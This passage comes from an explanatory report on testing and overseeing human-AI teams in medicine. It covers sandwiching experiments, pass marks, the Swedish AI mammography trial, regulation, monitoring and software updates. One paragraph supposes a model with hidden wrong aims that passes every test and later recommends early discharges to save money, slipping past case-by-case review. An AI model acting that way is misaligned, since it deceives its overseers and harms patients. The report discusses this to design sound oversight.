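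Sandwiching answers part of the objection, because the judge in a sandwiching experiment can't grade the question either, and only the evaluator has the answer key. But the results may not carry over to every kind of question. Experts can settle the questions in these experiments because evidence exists and they know how to weigh it, and the judge may benefit from the same evidence, as Khan and colleagues' judges did from verified quotations. If the question is whether a new research plan will work, there is no text that a model could quote to show the judge the answer.

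Failures therefore probably carry over to harder questions better than successes do. If judges approve wrong answers even when they can find good evidence with a search and earn a bonus for finding it, they are unlikely to do better where such evidence is scarce. A success, however, may depend on evidence that harder questions lack.

An evaluator can at least sort the gradable questions by difficulty and check whether judges make more errors on the harder ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites an analysis of four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger, although debate held up best. Recchia and colleagues also call for tests with harder problems and more capable models. A steady error rate across the gradable questions would be reassuring, but the hardest questions could still fall outside the range tested.

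Some questions have no answer yet but will have one later, such as whether an experiment will succeed. The evaluator can record the judge's decision now and score it when the result arrives. This is slow, and it works only for questions whose answers eventually become known.

Experts may also be able to rule out a wrong answer without knowing the right one. A cardiologist might be sure that a patient's problem isn't the heart but have no idea what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses judgements of this kind to evaluate models without ground truth. In the simplest case, each question has *k* options and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones, chosen at random. A wrong answer then has a 1 in *k* − 1 chance of being the option ruled out, so

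accuracy = 1 − (*k* − 1) × share of answers that the experts ruled out.

If a judge and a model settle on an option that an expert has ruled out in 10% of four-option questions, their estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. This estimate assumes that the expert chooses at random which wrong option to rule out. Experts may find it easiest to rule out options that nobody would pick, which would make the pair look more accurate than it is.

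## Deciding whether the pair is good enough to use

Test results alone can't tell a hospital whether to use a model. The hospital also has to choose a pass mark, and at least three are reasonable:

- the pair does better than present practice
- the pair does no worse than its better member would alone
- the pair does not do much worse than people alone on the cases the model gets wrong

Here are invented results for doctors deciding which of 1,000 patients need urgent care.

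| Correct decisions | Doctors alone | Model alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (880 patients) | 728 | 880 | 818 |
| Model wrong (120 patients) | 72 | 0 | 42 |
| All 1,000 patients | 800 | 880 | 860 |

The pair gets 60 more patients right than present practice, if doctors now work alone, but 20 fewer than the model alone. On the patients the model gets wrong, doctors are right 60% of the time without its help and 35% with it, so the pair also fails the third mark unless the hospital will accept a 25-point fall.

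The first mark shows whether patients would be better off than they are today. The second matters only if the hospital could let the model decide alone. The third matters most where a single mistake can kill someone, or where the model may get harder cases than those in the test. A hospital should choose its marks before it sees the results, or it may choose whichever one the pair passes.

### The Swedish mammography trial

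Present practice sometimes involves more than one person. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, so a new arrangement has to match two people. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI.

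The AI software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The trial therefore tested the whole workflow, including the rule for how many radiologists read each scan.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
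|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rates of cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one. They were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed.

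Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, the largest increase they would tolerate. The workflow passed because 1.18 is below 1.20, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%. An 18% increase would mean about one more interval cancer for every 3,200 women.

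The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was significant (*p* = 0.031), but about two-thirds of it came from finding more cancers at screening and a third from fewer interval cancers. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by 0.21 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds would be a better test, because if the women screened with AI go on to have fewer cancers than the others, the software was finding cancers earlier.

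The trial is strong evidence that the workflow is at least as good as current practice and takes much less work. It had no group in which the software decided alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists and the software together did better than the software would have done alone.

### Real work and the laboratory

A trial in real work includes conditions that are hard to recreate in a laboratory. Radiologists in the Swedish trial read scans at their normal pace, fewer than 1% of the women had cancer, and a missed cancer could harm a patient. The results took years because interval cancers appear only with time.

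These conditions can change whether AI or people look better. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in breast imaging, cites a review that measured how well each separated mammograms with cancer from those without. In laboratory studies, AI alone scored 0.87 and human readers 0.81, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. When researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in real screening, the two did about equally well. A hospital that relied on the laboratory studies would have overestimated the benefit of replacing its radiologists with AI.

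A tool can also fail for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Researchers discovered the causes, which lay in the clinics, only by going there.

Laboratory studies are better at showing what people do when the model is wrong, because researchers can include many such cases and show readers the same scans with and without AI. In the British study that did something similar, when readers used the software, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed. This is compatible with the Swedish result, because a workflow can find more cancers overall while making people worse at finding the ones the software misses. A hospital therefore needs a laboratory test for the third pass mark and a trial in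 real work for the first.

### If the model does better alone

In the invented results, removing the doctors would lead to 20 more correct decisions per 1,000 patients. Experiments have also found that, on average, pairs do worse than their better member. A wrong decision harms a patient just as much whether it comes from a doctor overruling the model or from the model itself. Doctors' time is also scarce, and they could spend it on other patients.

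More capable models may be harder to supervise. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* argues that people trust an accurate system more and are then less likely to notice when it fails.

One argument for keeping the doctors is that the test may not resemble the cases to come. The National Academies warn that a neural network can struggle with data even slightly different from its training data, and cite a Tesla that mistook the moon for a traffic light. Suppose that on unfamiliar cases the model alone is right 40% of the time and the pair 60%. On familiar cases the model is ahead by two points, as in the table. If a share *u* of cases are unfamiliar, the pair does better overall when

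20*u* > 2(1 − *u*),

which means when *u* is more than about 9%. If mistakes on unfamiliar cases do ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 1%.

This argument works only if the pair does better on unfamiliar cases. The nurses who saw misleading predictions did worse on patients they could judge well alone, so a hospital can't assume that its doctors will correct the model on cases it handles badly. It should test the doctors and the model together on scans from new equipment, patients from other regions and rare diseases.

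Even a large test can miss a rare and dangerous error. If a model makes no dangerous mistakes in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 1,000 cases that is 0.3%, or up to 150 dangerous mistakes a year in a hospital that sees 50,000 patients a year. A model may also repeat the same mistake at every hospital that uses it, whereas doctors' mistakes vary more. A person who reviews each case might catch some of the model's mistakes, but evaluators would also need to measure how many.

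Accountability is a weaker reason to have a person approve every decision. Patients need somebody who can explain a decision, correct it and compensate them, but a hospital can do that even if no doctor reviewed the case. A doctor who has 30 seconds per case and no independent information will take the blame for mistakes they had little chance of preventing.

The last argument concerns models with the wrong aims. Such a model might do well in every test and later recommend discharging patients early to save money, even though this is bad for them. No one will notice if no one looks at its decisions. But people who approve the decisions one at a time might also miss the problem, because each could seem reasonable by itself and the pattern might emerge only across hundreds of patients. The hospital therefore needs people who compare many decisions and have the power to stop the model. The developer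 still has to study the model's internal workings.

The argument for letting the model decide alone is strongest when the model is well ahead on cases from real work, the kinds of cases rarely change, and mistakes are found quickly and can be corrected. When those conditions don't hold, a two-point lead in a test is a poor reason to remove the doctors.

### Dividing the work

A hospital can also give some decisions to the model and others to people. In the invented example, the model might be right on 679 of the 700 patients it is surest about and 201 of the other 300. If doctors working alone would get 225 of those 300 right, giving them the 300 and the model the 700 produces

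679 + 225 = 904

correct decisions. That is 24 more than the model alone and 44 more than the pair.

The main danger is that nobody sees the 21 patients whom the model confidently misjudges. The Swedish workflow was more cautious, because a radiologist still read every scan and the software only decided which ones needed a second reader. A hospital that lets the model decide some cases alone could have doctors judge a random 5% of those cases without seeing its answers. That sample would be 35 of the 700 cases and would contain, on average, one of the model's mistakes. This wouldn't protect most of the misjudged patients, but over several months it would show whether the model's error rate was rising.

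Another arrangement keeps the people and the software independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's results. If the software's risk score was above a set level, the scan went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This prevents the software from influencing the first two readings, but it doesn't save the radiologists any work.

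### What official bodies ask for

Medical-device regulators come closest to asking for a pair evaluation. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, calls for assessing "the performance of the human-AI team, rather than just the device in isolation". The assessment should consider users' skills, their understanding of the device's limits and the potential for over-reliance. Under a separate principle, tests should reflect use by the team in clinically relevant conditions. These are guiding principles rather than law, and they set no pass mark. A manufacturer could follow them and still report only that doctors do better with the device than without it.

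The National Academies also want evidence about the pair. Their report concerns the US military and recommends research rather than setting rules. It calls for methods to test people and AI together at and beyond the limits of what the AI can handle. It acknowledges that a team can do worse than people working without AI, and says that training users can never replace proper design and testing.

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and whether the evidence covers unusual conditions. EASA's detailed specifications on trustworthy AI are still proposals.

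Under EASA's approach, a tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, which makes the quality of human checking especially important. A person who sees the tool's answer first and then looks for problems may be neither thorough nor independent, as the mammogram readers and nurses showed. An airline that wants to use this exemption should have to show how many planted errors its staff catch.

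*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) offers a way to turn such evidence into a decision. Its framework grades a design as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in each of ten areas, including safety, human factors and efficiency. Designers may accept a tolerable result in one area in exchange for better results elsewhere. The framework excludes generative AI, so it doesn't yet cover language models.

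EU law regulates the person's abilities more than the pair's results. The current text of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

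Article 14 therefore requires more than a person's presence, but it doesn't require anyone to measure whether that person catches mistakes. Being aware of automation bias is a weak requirement, since in the Pakistani trial even physicians trained to judge a model's output did worse when its advice was wrong.

These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU product laws. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Under the omnibus, organisations also no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about AI, but they must still support their learning.

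### Monitoring after release

IMDRF's principles call for devices to be monitored in real use, and EASA suggests asking how an operator would detect declining performance. Each month, a hospital could check 200 randomly chosen decisions by the pair against what later happened to the patients. The sample has to include cases where the doctor and the model agreed, because complaints and disagreements won't reveal the mistakes that both of them make.

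If the pair is normally right 86% of the time, its monthly score will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. An alarm set at 81% would go off falsely in about one year out of four. If the pair's accuracy really fell to 80%, the alarm would detect it in about two months out of three. An alarm set at 79% would almost never go off falsely, but it would detect the same fall in only about one month out of three.

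Where outcomes take years to appear, as with interval cancers, the hospital needs earlier signs. It could track how often doctors overrule the model, but this rate is hard to interpret on its own. A fall from 10% to 3% might mean that the model has improved or that doctors have stopped checking. Occasionally giving doctors practice cases that the model is known to get wrong would help to distinguish the two.

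### When an update calls for a new test

The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions* compared it with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, which surfaced later, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. The update therefore improved the software mainly on cancers that radiologists had already found, rather than on interval cancers, where they most needed help.

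An update can even make the pair worse without changing the model's accuracy, so an evaluation of the model alone would find no change. In the invented example, the model is wrong about 120 patients and doctors catch 42 of those errors. Suppose an update corrects 60 of the errors and introduces 60 new ones. If doctors still catch 35% of the 60 familiar errors that remain but only 10% of the new ones, they catch 27 errors instead of 42, and the pair's score falls from 860 to 845.

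The National Academies recommend testing with users before every software update, particularly if it changes what users see or how the system behaves. Running a full trial each time would be impractical for a model that changes every few weeks. A hospital can instead run the old and new versions on the same saved cases and use the differences to decide how much to test.

| What changed | What to test again |
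|---|---|
| Nothing in the answers or the display | The model alone, on the saved cases |
| Some answers | People with the model, on the cases where its answers changed and a sample of the others |
| The display, explanations or confidence scores | People with the model, including cases where it is wrong |
| The underlying model, the task or the kind of patient | People alone, the model alone and the pair |

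The hospital first has to know that an update has happened. IMDRF says that manufacturers should tell users about the scope and timing of updates, but notes that a medical product may use a general AI model that its manufacturer doesn't control. The contract should therefore fix the version or guarantee notice of any change. The hospital can then install the update at half its clinics first, compare their results with those of the other clinics over the same weeks, and go back to the old version if the new one does worse.
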